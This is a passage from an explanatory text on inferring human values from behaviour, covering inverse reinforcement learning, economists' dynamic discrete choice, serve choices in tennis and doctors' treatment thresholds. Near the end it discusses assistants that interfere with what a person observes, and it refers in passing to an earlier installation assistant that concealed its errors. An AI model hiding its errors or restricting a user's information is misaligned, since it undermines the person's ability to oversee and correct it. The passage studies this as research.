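Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the three descriptions, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the contrived pairs are among the simplest that fit the behavior. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

Take the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward that fit Mira's policy. A few more lines can apply the planner to the reward, which gives the policy. A few more can turn the policy into any of the contrived pairs. For the rational version, the program only has to give a reward of 1 for the action the policy picks and then search for the highest reward. So

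length of contrived pair ≤ length of shortest pair that fits + c,

where c covers the extra lines and doesn't depend on how complicated Mira is. If her true planner and reward took a billion bits to describe, reversing both would add little more than two minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to favour her true values over their opposites.

Banning the three pairs would leave many others. For instance, a learner could describe Mira as having no values indoors and as perfectly rational outdoors. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the problem remains if the measure of complexity includes a program's running time. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, notes that the proof doesn't clearly apply to the complexity penalties used in machine learning, though he thinks those would probably fail too.

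The proof shows that the contrived pairs are nearly as simple as possible, but not that they are simpler than the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue separately that they are simpler, and call this a conjecture. They point out that a true account of someone's planner has to specify how far each bias affects each decision. In one study, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and may change their answers when the questions come in a different order. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that separating a person's values from their biases takes a lot of information that isn't in the policy.

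This part of the argument is weaker, because the true pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce the policy. If people's behaviour comes from values and a planning process, the shortest program that reproduces it might contain both. A learner that always chose the shortest program would then find the true pair. But that program might be only a few bits shorter than the alternatives, and one of them could be shorter in a different programming language.

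### Assumptions and evidence from elsewhere

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning values is hopeless. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about how values lead to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because no amount of observation can establish them.

Some assumptions concern what people know. Suppose someone texts Mira before lunch on some days to say that the café is closed, and on those days she eats at the noodle bar. If the learner assumes that she believes the texts and wants lunch, it can infer that she thought the café was open on the other days. Without those assumptions, it could treat the texts as just another feature of her surroundings and conclude that she hates noodles except after getting a text.

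In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how many assumptions a learner would need. In his optimistic case, people label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, which help the learner interpret psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias. These texts contain far more information about what people want than the labels do. Without the labels, the learner could treat the texts as more behaviour to predict, the way a voter might treat a dishonest politician's speech.

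In Armstrong's pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate. He thinks the bias of being willing to pay more after seeing a high number is formally very similar to the preference of being willing to pay more for better chocolate. The learner would then sort the labelled examples correctly but make large mistakes elsewhere. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the examples wouldn't determine the boundary between biases and preferences.

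In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone might buy doughnuts every day but approve of a plan that takes her to the vegetarian café. If her underlying preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. The learner still has to determine whether her behavior or her approval is less biased, and it can't detect a bias that affects both equally.

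A learner might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and calls rather than folds against Bob. She may want to win his money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that his cards are better. Both explanations fit her action, although one reward is the exact negative of the other.

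If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could read the code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But the engineer would have to know that a variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. With a human brain, someone would first have to find out which activity represents what.

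### Learning how people err

A less ambitious approach is to learn people's biases from data while making a few assumptions about them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network as the planner. They assumed a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That assumption isn't enough by itself, because someone could consistently do the opposite of what they want. In one version, they therefore also used tasks where the person's rewards are known, as Reddy and colleagues did to infer beliefs. In another, they assumed the person is close to rational, and trained the network to imitate a perfect planner before adjusting it to fit the person.

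They tested both on simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 mazes with seven squares that had a positive or negative reward. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, some gave in to temptation or took detours to avoid it, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Others were over- or underconfident about where their actions would take them. Each type also had a version that made random errors. The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the learned rewards, averaged over all the demonstrators:

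| What the learner does | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumes Boltzmann-rational choice | 80% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 85–86% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, without that start | −4% to 3% |

The last row is close to what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without the assumption that people are roughly rational, the learned rewards were almost worthless. They were also hard to recognize as worthless, because one of the learners in that row predicted 72% of a perfect planner's actions in mazes with rearranged walls, while no other learner that Shah and colleagues tested predicted more than 64%. Accurate predictions of someone's actions are therefore poor evidence that a learner has found what that person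 wants.

Another drawback of learning the planner was that the neural network planned imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning formula, the learner collected 98% of the reward for demonstrators who planned perfectly, compared with about 87% for the learned versions. The exact formula also did better for every biased demonstrator that made no random errors, although it didn't include their biases. But for a demonstrator whose only flaw was random errors, the learner collected 9% with the exact formula, compared with about 90% for the learned versions.

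Biased demonstrators usually reached the best square eventually, which may be why ignoring their biases did so little harm. Mira's case is harder because she never reaches the meal she wanted. Shah and colleagues also had 8,000 demonstrations from each type of demonstrator, which is more examples than anyone has of one person making the same kind of plan.

A known bias can even make someone's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids both rewards, whichever they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the preference, but an overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

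### How wrong a model of behaviour can be

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much error in the model a learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in a learned reward by comparing how it and the true reward rank policies. The error is 0 if the rankings match, 1 if one reverses the other, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They call a model robust up to ε if a learner that uses it always learns a reward with an error of at most ε.

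For the Boltzmann model, they prove that this holds exactly when the person acts as the model would predict for some reward within ε of the true one. Any wrong value of β passes this test, because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. But if the learner is even slightly wrong about how the person discounts the future or where they expect an action to lead, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible. A learner that doesn't account for Mira's belief that the café is open makes such a mistake.

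A small mistake about discounting can matter a lot. Suppose Mira can reach a restaurant directly or through a park. She discounts by 0.9 per step, but the learner assumes 0.91. The learner can add a reward of 910 for entering the park and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.91 these cancel out (910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0), so the new reward predicts the same behaviour as before. At her actual discount rate, the park route gains 910 − 900 = 10. If the two routes otherwise differ by only 1, this could make the wrong one look better. Scaling up both rewards would make the error as large as we like.

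Different rewards can also lead to the same behaviour because of what a person believes about where actions lead. Suppose a person thinks the ground is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to take them right, diagonally up or diagonally down. The average reward they expect is 1 if each outcome is worth 1, and also if going straight right is worth −1 and each diagonal is worth 2, so they behave the same under both rewards. On firm ground, where a step to the right always goes right, the step earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

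Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed behaviour itself, such as those from a limited sample. In the worst case, these can completely reverse the inferred ranking. Two people with very weak, opposite preferences both behave almost randomly, so a tiny error can make one look like the other. Ruling out small rewards doesn't solve this, because large rewards can cancel out along every route and leave only a weak preference.

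These are worst-case results, so a single counterexample is enough to break a guarantee, even if it is unrealistic. Few people would value entering a park at 910 and leaving it at −1,000. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, provided the true reward isn't excluded. Their longer paper cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, but better models led to smaller ones. An imperfect model can therefore still be useful, but its accuracy at predicting behaviour doesn't guarantee that the inferred values are close to the truth.

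### People who are still learning

Mira will probably start checking the café's opening hours after a few wasted walks, and someone new to a city has to try restaurants before she knows which she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies what an observer can infer from a person who is still learning. The observer sees what the person does but not how much she enjoys it.

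The paper considers two assumptions about how people improve. One is that the person has no regret in the long run. This means the total value she loses by not always choosing the best option grows more slowly than the number of choices, so her average loss per choice approaches zero. An observer can then find good options just by copying her most recent choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than hers.

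But the observer can't learn how much she values the other options. Suppose she eats at the same café every day. She has no regret if the café is worth 1 and everywhere else is worth 0, or if all the restaurants are equally good. Whatever values the observer predicts, they will be wrong in at least one of these cases, and watching more lunches doesn't reduce the error. This becomes a problem if the café closes and she asks for a recommendation.

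The other assumption is that she makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on her current estimates, and that these estimates approach the true values. The observer can then calculate the values from how often she picks each option, as a learner could from an evaluator's comparisons.

Her early choices distort this calculation, but less over time. Suppose the true difference is 2. She picks at random for the first 20 lunches, then picks the better restaurant 88% of the time. After 100 lunches, the observer estimates a difference of about 1.4, and after 1,000 about 1.9. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error approaches zero, both for simple choices and for tasks with many steps. Their proof requires the observer to know β, and their bound on the error is weak if the person choosing rarely picks some options. They conjecture that an observer can also closely match her eventual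 choice probabilities.

These results don't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because they assume that the person is moving towards what she truly values. They also assume that she experiences the true reward of each choice and that her remaining mistakes fade. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that perfect Boltzmann-rational choice would require her to estimate the values perfectly, which real people can't do. The assumptions also don't cover someone who finds her favourite café closed, never goes back and never learns that it has reopened. She would eat noodles every day from then on, and an observer who relied on either assumption would conclude that she likes noodles at least as much as the café.

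## Tennis players choosing where to serve

An observer watching Mira has to infer both what she wants to eat and what she believes about the café. With a professional tennis player, the observer has less to infer and can safely assume that the player wants to win. Economists have used this assumption to infer what players believe about their own serves.

Their method comes from dynamic discrete choice, a branch of economics that began in the 1980s and infers people's preferences from series of decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey it alongside inverse reinforcement learning and show that the two fields use nearly the same mathematics. In both, a person's choices depend on rewards, patience (the discount factor γ) and beliefs about what follows each action. Both also use the Boltzmann formula, but economists usually explain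 the randomness by assuming that people always pick what is best for them at that moment, while responding to passing influences that the researcher can't see.

### Two equations for nine unknowns

A case with two states and two actions can help show whether choices reveal rewards, patience and beliefs all at once. A mechanic looks after a bus whose engine is either sound or worn, and each month she either services it or leaves it alone. A researcher who watches for long enough learns how often she services a sound engine and how often she services a worn one. How often she leaves each alone follows from these frequencies, so her choices supply two numbers.

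There are nine unknowns. Four are rewards, one for each action in each state. Four are her beliefs about how likely the engine is to be sound next month, again one for each action in each state. The last is γ. In larger problems, the unknowns outnumber the observations by more. With ten states and three actions, there are 301 unknowns, and choices supply only 20 numbers.

Let V be the total reward she expects from a given state onwards. With β = 1, the logarithm of her odds of servicing the engine is

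(reward for servicing − reward for leaving) + γ × (increase in the chance of a sound engine) × (V(sound) − V(worn)),

where the increase is the one she believes servicing brings about. If she services a sound engine 73% of the time, this sum equals 1. Here are four mechanics who would all do so:

| Reward for servicing minus reward for leaving | γ | Believed increase in the chance of a sound engine | V(sound) − V(worn) |
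|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 50 points | 5 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 100 points | 5 |
| −3 | 0.8 | 100 points | 5 |

The mechanic in the top row enjoys servicing engines but thinks it achieves nothing. The others dislike the work and do it so that the engine will be in better condition next month.

The problem goes beyond a shortage of equations. Choose any discount factor, any beliefs and any value V for each state, and set each reward to

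V(state) + log(how often she picks the action) − γ × (the average V she expects next month).

These rewards reproduce her choices exactly, so no record of choices can rule out any belief. Rawat and Rust credit the general result to several earlier papers, including one by Rust in 1994 and one by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for people who plan badly, but the mechanic plans perfectly given her beliefs, and her choices still don't determine her values.

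If we set V to zero everywhere, each reward is the logarithm of how often she picks the action. These rewards predict her behaviour perfectly until something changes. Suppose the company buys an engine that she knows will never wear out. The learner will predict that she still services it 73% of the time, but a mechanic who dislikes the work, with a reward difference of −1, will service it only 27% of the time.

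### Assuming that beliefs are correct

Economists usually solve this problem by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The researcher can then estimate the four probabilities from records of engines. If the researcher also assumes a value for γ, only the four rewards remain unknown. The researcher then fixes the reward for one action in each state, which Rawat and Rust call the anchor action. This leaves two unknowns and two equations.

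Rawat and Rust warn that fixing rewards in this way is far from harmless. Suppose the mechanic services sound engines 73% of the time and worn ones 88%. Servicing always leaves the engine sound. Without it, a sound engine wears out half the time and a worn one stays worn. She knows these odds, and her discount factor γ is 0.8. Servicing lowers her reward by 1 on a sound engine and by 2 on a worn one, but she does it because running a worn engine gives her 3.8 less reward than running a sound one.

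Suppose the researcher gets all the probabilities and γ right, but sets the reward for leaving the engine alone at zero in both states. This leaves out her reason for servicing it. The equations then give a reward of about +1.5 for servicing a sound engine and +3.1 for servicing a worn one. The researcher concludes that she enjoys the work and would rather have a worn engine, and the model still fits her choices perfectly.

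Some anchors are easier to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a study of readers of serialized fiction, in which the researchers assumed that someone who gives up on a story gets nothing further from it.

The assumption of correct beliefs is often harder to justify. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that young people deciding whether to go to college face the same problem as the economists who study what college is worth, and those economists disagree. He also shows that if young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what they would earn, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude from their choices that they don't care about earnings.

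Newer methods that learn directly from recorded changes of state, without first estimating probabilities, still assume that people's beliefs are correct. An, Hu and Xiao (2018) drop this assumption and recover both beliefs and preferences from choices. They apply their method to women's decisions about paid work. By the argument above, any such method must restrict the rewards or the beliefs in some other way.

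### Inferring beliefs from serves

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) instead treat the reward as known. The server gets 1 for winning a service game and 0 for losing it. One player serves throughout the game, and the first player with at least four points and a two-point lead wins it. Each serve goes to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body, and a server who misses the first serve gets a second. The beliefs to infer are how likely the server thinks a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server thinks they are to win the point if it does. Reddy and colleagues likewise used tasks with known goals to learn people's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics.

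Knowing a server's goal isn't enough to identify the server's beliefs. Anderson and colleagues distinguish 298 situations by the score, whether it is a first or second serve, and the directions of the last two first serves. With three possible directions in each situation, there are 596 independent choice frequencies from which to estimate 1,788 beliefs. They therefore assume that the beliefs follow a pattern with 32 parameters, in which the score matters only through the side of the court and whether it is a first or second serve.

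The data come from the Match Charting Project, whose volunteers record professional matches serve by serve. Anderson and colleagues downloaded 3,587 matches with 548,302 serves. Their main analysis covers hard-court matches between six men who had all been ranked first in the world, divided into ten server-receiver pairs. A pair typically had only 100 to 200 service games.

If a server uses several directions in the same situation and is playing as well as possible, all of them must give the same chance of winning. Otherwise he could gain by using the best one more often. An influential 2001 study by Mark Walker and John Wooders found equal chances, and a 2023 study of nearly 500,000 serves agreed. Anderson and colleagues rejected equal chances of winning the point for nine of the ten pairings. They attribute the difference from the earlier results largely to accounting for previous serves.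 When they left previous serves out, they could reject equality for only two pairings.

To infer the servers' beliefs, they estimated the chance of winning with each serve direction in two ways. One estimate used only the results of the serves. The other also required the server's choices to be the best available given those chances, apart from passing influences of size λ. In this model, the log-odds of choosing one direction over another are the difference in the believed chance of winning, divided by λ. With λ = 0.01, a server picks a direction 73% of the time if he thinks it is one percentage point better, and over 99% of the time if he thinks it is five percentage points better. The estimates of λ were small, so servers who varied their direction must have thought the options nearly equal, even though the results of the serves showed that the options often weren't.

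The inferred beliefs are uncertain. Anderson and colleagues fitted them to the results as well as to the choices, which pulls the estimates towards the truth. Other beliefs might explain the choices equally well. A larger λ would also explain why servers vary their direction, without assuming any false beliefs, but it fitted the data less well.

### Short-sighted planning or false beliefs

The inferred beliefs also depend on how far ahead the server plans. Anderson and colleagues compared servers who try to win each serve, each point or the whole game. The table shows the chance of winning a service game for five of the ten pairings. The middle columns are based on the probabilities estimated from results alone, and on the assumption that the receiver doesn't adapt.

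| Server and receiver | With his actual serves | Best serves for winning each point | Best serves for winning the game | Chance he would have to believe in, if he plans the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 65.0% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 71.7% | 86.0% | 86.9% | 58.4% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 84.8% | 92.7% | 93.7% | 79.7% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81.8% | 87.0% | 87.7% | 75.9% |
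| Sampras to Agassi | 86.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 75.7% |

Planning only one point ahead causes very little of the loss, so Anderson and colleagues attribute most of it to false beliefs. The estimated loss is about 6 to 20 percentage points across the ten pairings. Small advantages add up over a game, so a server who raises his share of points won from 50% to 55% raises his share of games won from 50% to 62%.

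If the servers were planning whole games, most of them would have to be implausibly pessimistic about their chances of winning. Sampras won 88.5% of his service games against Agassi in these data, but he would have had to believe his chance was about 76%. The model of whole-game planning fitted best for only one pairing, Djokovic serving to Nadal. So even an observer who knows someone's goal will misjudge their beliefs if the observer is wrong about how they plan.

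Anderson and colleagues found gains in all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface that they tested. To check that the gains didn't depend on exact estimates, they recalculated them with 500 random variations of the probabilities, and the best serves still did better. But the variations were centred on the original estimates, so a direction that looked good in 150 games partly by luck would still look good in most of the variations.

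The data also leave out the speed and spin of the serve and where the receiver stood. A server might choose a direction because he noticed something the record doesn't show, or he might be saving energy for a later game. The model would treat either reason as a belief about his chances. Anderson and colleagues say that only an experiment on court could confirm the gains. They don't advise players to adopt the calculated serves, because a receiver would eventually learn to predict them.

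### Asking people for their probabilities

Manski's alternative is to ask people what they expect. Since the early 1990s, economists have asked survey respondents for the percentage chance that they will, for example, lose their job or be the victim of a crime. A researcher who asked the mechanic four such questions would not have to assume that her beliefs are correct, but would still need γ and two of the rewards.

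Manski illustrates the need for this with the ultimatum game. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which many researchers take as a sign of fairness. Manski considers two kinds of proposer. The selfish one cares only about her own payment, while the fair one wants to maximize the product of the two payments. With $100 to divide, their best offers depend on how they expect the other person to respond:

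| What the proposer expects | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for half | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for the whole sum | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six proposers offer half. By asking proposers what they expect, a researcher can tell the selfish from the fair in the top and bottom rows, but not in the middle row, where both have the same beliefs and make the same offer. To tell those two apart, the researcher would also have to change the game. If the other person had to accept any division, the selfish proposer would offer nothing and the fair one would still offer half.

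Asking people what they believe is easy, but their answers may be poor. People often round their probabilities, and an answer of "50%" may mean only that they have no idea. Manski suggests letting people give a range of probabilities instead. He also notes that predicting what people will do in a new setting may require knowing how they would form their expectations there, which a survey of their current beliefs can't measure.

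People may also describe one belief and act on another. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) asked eight college players to mark the best places to aim their serves. The players then hit 567 serves at the marks. Aiming near the lines makes a serve harder to return but more likely to miss. In 57 of 64 combinations of player, target, and first or second serve, the mark was closer to the lines than the centre of the player's actual serves was. The actual serves were much closer than the marks to the best place to aim, as calculated from each player's accuracy.

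A learner that relied on the marks would therefore have overestimated how reckless the players were. This shows that a stated plan can be a worse guide than behaviour, even among people who have practised the task for years. It isn't a direct test of Manski's method, because the players gave locations rather than probabilities, and some chose theirs while teammates were present. The gap could also come from how they hit the ball.

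### Changing beliefs without changing values

A researcher can also look for something that affects what people believe but not what they want. A weather forecast changes how likely people think rain is, but presumably not how much they enjoy a dry picnic. If their plans change with the forecast, their beliefs must be the reason. A student's ability would be a poor choice in research on college decisions, since it may affect both what they expect to earn and how much they enjoy studying.

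When Ben judged the delivery cart, he picked the fast clip 12% of the time. From this the learner could infer only that v − pc = −2, where v is the value he places on speed, p is his estimate of the chance of a collision and c is how bad he thinks one would be. Suppose a developer recruits many evaluators like Ben and gives a randomly chosen half of them a report on the cart's brakes. Those who read it pick the fast clip 38% of the time, so for them v − p′c = −0.5, where p′ is their new estimate of the chance. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (p − p′)c = 1.5. A probability can't fall by more than 1, so c must be at least 1.5.

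To learn more, the learner needs to know how much the report changed the evaluators' beliefs. If evaluators without the report say 75% and those with it say 37.5%, the learner can infer that c = 4 and v = 1, which are Ben's real values. The two methods work better together because the survey provides the probabilities and the report provides a second equation.

The calculation fails if the report also changes what people want or what they think the developer wants to hear. Suppose the report made readers like speed more, and this accounts for 0.5 of the 1.5. The true penalty for a collision would then be about 2.7, but the learner would still infer 4. Shaheen and colleagues faced this problem with their texts about slippery ground, which affected people's feedback in ways that their danger ratings didn't capture. A report also has no effect on someone who doesn't believe it.

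### Measuring what evaluators believe

Developers can give evaluators of AI systems a known goal by paying them for accuracy. An evaluator could watch the robot hand through the front camera and bet on whether it is touching the ball. If she cares about the money and understands the odds, her bets would show that she puts the chance at 0.8. The learner could then use this figure to interpret her ratings of the same clips, although the ambiguity from the single camera would remain.

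Asking evaluators about their beliefs works less well when they have never thought about the thing in question. If developers ask the code reviewer how likely it is that a visitor could read the whole database, she may look again and find the flaw. Her answer then no longer describes what she believed when she approved the code. If the developers wait until she has submitted her rating, the question can't affect the rating, but it can still change her belief before she answers. They could ask other reviewers instead, but those reviewers may not have missed the same flaw.

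The assumption of correct beliefs is harder to defend for evaluators than for tennis players. A professional player sees the result of every serve within seconds and plays for large prizes, but Anderson and colleagues still found large errors. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers may never learn which were wrong.

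## Decisions under uncertainty that reveal more than decisions under certainty

Limited information can make a person's values easier to infer, although it made them harder to infer in most of the cases so far. A doctor with a perfect test for heart attacks would treat every patient who is having one and send everyone else home. Almost any other doctor would do the same, so her decisions wouldn't show how she weighs needless treatment against a missed heart attack. Without the test, she would have to decide how much risk justifies treatment, and that depends on her values.

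Laidlaw and Russell work out how much decisions under uncertainty reveal about preferences in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021). They use inverse decision theory, a framework that earlier researchers developed for doctors' treatment decisions. A person repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision without knowing which answer is right, and the learner infers how bad she considers each of the two possible mistakes.

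### Finding the doctor's threshold

Suppose the doctor assigns these losses to the four outcomes: 0 for sending a healthy patient home, 3 for treating a healthy patient, 1 for treating a heart attack and 8 for missing one. Her decisions depend only on how much worse each mistake is than the right decision. Needless treatment adds a loss of 3 − 0 = 3, and a missed heart attack adds 8 − 1 = 7. Dividing both by their sum gives c = 0.3 for needless treatment and 1 − c = 0.7 for a missed heart attack. Any four losses reduce to a single c between 0 and 1 in this way, as long as the right decision is always better than the wrong one.

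If a patient has a probability q of having a heart attack, treatment has an expected cost of c(1 − q) and sending the patient home has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. Treatment is at least as good when q ≥ c, so c is also the doctor's threshold for treatment. Here is what three doctors with different values would do:

| Probability of a heart attack | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
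| 0% | Send home | Send home | Send home |
| 20% | Treat | Send home | Send home |
| 50% | Treat | Treat | Send home |
| 100% | Treat | Treat | Treat |

The doctors disagree only about the uncertain patients. If every patient's probability is 0% or 100%, any c between 0 and 1 fits the decisions, so no method can reliably estimate c, however many decisions there are.

Now suppose the probabilities vary and the learner knows them. If the doctor treats a patient at 0.60 and sends one home at 0.15, c is above 0.15 and at most 0.60. If she then treats someone at 0.32 and sends someone home at 0.28, c must lie between those two values. A patient at 0.85 doesn't narrow the range further, because the learner can already predict that the doctor will treat them.

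With N patients spread evenly between 0 and 1, the nearest patient on each side of the threshold c is about 1/N away on average, so the interval that contains c is about 0.1 wide after 20 decisions and 0.01 wide after 200. An estimate based on how often someone makes a choice improves more slowly, and needs a hundred times as much data to become ten times as precise. The doctor's threshold is easier to find because Laidlaw and Russell assume that she never makes random errors.

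When an evaluator compares known outcomes without error, the choices reveal only how the evaluator ranks those outcomes. A doctor's choices reveal more when she is unsure what is wrong with her patients. Each choice is then between two gambles, and the odds at which she switches show how much worse she considers one mistake than the other.

### How many decisions the learner needs

The number of decisions needed depends on how many patients are close to the threshold. Let p_c be a number such that a share of at least p_c × ε of patients falls within ε below c, and at least the same share within ε above it. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate is within ε of c with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of decisions m satisfies

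m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability, this gives 74 decisions when the patients are spread evenly (p_c = 1) and 738 when patients near the threshold are a tenth as common. They also prove that, in general, no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

Uncertainty helps only if the doctor's beliefs vary around her threshold c. If every patient has either a 1% or a 99% probability of a heart attack, she is never certain, but the learner can conclude only that c is probably between 0.01 and 0.99. Giving her no information doesn't help either. If 10% of patients are having heart attacks and she can't tell them apart, she will treat all of them or none, which shows only whether c is above 0.1. The learner learns most when the doctor's evidence distinguishes patients from one another but leaves many of them near the threshold.

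### Doctors who ignore some of the evidence

A doctor in a busy emergency room may look only at blood pressure and heart rate. Suppose these suggest a 40% chance of a heart attack, but a heart tracing in the patient's file would lower it to 5%. If she treats the patient without reading the tracing, her decision shows that c is at most 0.40. A learner that assumes she read it will conclude that c is at most 0.05.

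If the learner knows which evidence she uses, it can calculate the probabilities from that evidence alone and look for the threshold as before. The same formula gives the number of decisions, but p_c now describes how these new probabilities are distributed. The result also covers other limits on how she decides, as long as raising c only moves patients from being treated to being sent home.

If the learner doesn't know which evidence she uses, it has to work this out as well. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the sufficient number of decisions is then proportional to

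(α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c.

Here d measures the variety of decision rules she might be using, and α limits how quickly the rules for different kinds of evidence can diverge as c changes. For small errors, halving the error now takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. If she uses only a few of the items in a long medical record, the number of decisions needed grows in proportion to the number of items she uses, but only logarithmically with the number available.

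Sometimes no α is large enough, and then c may not be identifiable. In one of Laidlaw and Russell's examples, each case has two measurements that are always both positive or both negative. Suppose these are two blood tests, and the doctor treats exactly the patients with positive results. If she reads only the first test, a patient at her cut-off has a 40% chance of being ill, so c = 0.4. If she reads only the second, the chance is 60%, so c = 0.6. As with the flats, the two properties never vary separately, so the learner can't tell which mistake she considers worse. Her decision about a patient with one positive and one negative result would show which test she uses.

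Knowing that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal isn't enough to identify c. Suppose c = 0.3 but she treats everyone above 0.2. Needlessly treating a patient at probability q adds c − q to her expected loss compared with sending them home, which averages 0.05 for patients between 0.2 and 0.3. If a tenth of her patients fall in that range, her mistake adds only 0.005 to the expected loss per patient, but the learner will infer that c = 0.2. Laidlaw and Russell prove that, without further assumptions about her errors, c can remain unidentifiable however close to optimal she is.

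### Doctors who misjudge the risk

Even a doctor who reads the whole record may draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose c = 0.3, but she overestimates how common heart attacks are, which doubles the odds she gives each patient. A patient with a true probability of 0.18 has odds of about 3 to 14. She thinks the odds are 3 to 7, which is a probability of 0.3, so she starts treating at a true probability of 0.18.

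A learner that uses the true probabilities and assumes she does too will infer that c = 0.18 and conclude that she considers a missed heart attack 4.7 times as bad as needless treatment, when she considers it only 2.3 times as bad. This ratio is off by exactly the factor by which she misjudges the odds. Her decisions still fit a single threshold perfectly, so the learner can't detect the mistake from them.

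An assistant that used c = 0.18 would reproduce her mistake. It would treat a patient with a true probability of 0.25, although by her own values the expected loss is 0.225 from treatment and 0.175 from sending the patient home. A learner that accounts for her doubling the odds can recover c = 0.3 and recommend better decisions than she makes. But, as with the tennis players, it needs some information besides her decisions.

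The same problem affects one use that Laidlaw and Russell propose, which is to estimate c separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance, to check whether a doctor applies the same standard to both. Suppose she does, but doubles the odds only for insured patients. The learner will estimate a threshold of 0.18 for insured patients and 0.30 for uninsured ones, which wrongly suggests that she considers a missed heart attack worse when the patient has insurance.

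Laidlaw and Russell assume that the learner knows how the evidence relates to the right decision, and acknowledge that this is rarely true. Sometimes the learner can estimate the relationship from later outcomes. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) examines doctors deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics for urinary tract infections days before the test results arrived. The results came in whether or not the doctor had prescribed anything, so the paper uses them to predict each patient's chance of infection. For 160 of the 194 doctors, a statistical test didn't reject the hypothesis that the doctor's beliefs matched these predictions. This doesn't prove those doctors judged the risk correctly, because the test may miss small errors.

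Laidlaw and Russell also assume that people minimize expected loss. Someone who gives small risks extra weight will start treating at a lower probability, and the learner will again wrongly infer a stronger dislike of missed heart attacks.

### An assistant that limits what a person sees

The doctor's patients happen to be uncertain, but an assistant could also change what a person sees in order to learn more about her. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study when this would benefit the person. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a reward function, but only the person knows it. The assistant therefore gains from learning her preferences and has no goals that conflict with hers.

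An action interferes with the human's observations if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effects and immediate reward but gave her strictly more information. The other action gives her more information if she could reconstruct what she would have seen under the interfering action from what she sees under the other one, for example by deleting or scrambling some of what she sees.

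If an assistant has no information that the user lacks, at least one optimal pair of strategies for them involves no interference. Suppose an assistant tries to install CUDA with a 50% chance of success, and logging is off. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 to the user if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she does better not to. If the assistant turns logging on, she can run the experiment only after a success, which is worth 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore turns logging on and reveals its errors, unlike the earlier installation assistant.

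### Learning a preference from a disguised choice

However, the best pair of strategies may require the person to behave implausibly. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, she chooses one of two computers in a cluster for a job. Each is built for either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs are made by AMD or Intel. Later, the assistant chooses between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her. The right brand of CPU is worth 1 to her in the first choice, and the right type of machine is worth 10 in the second.

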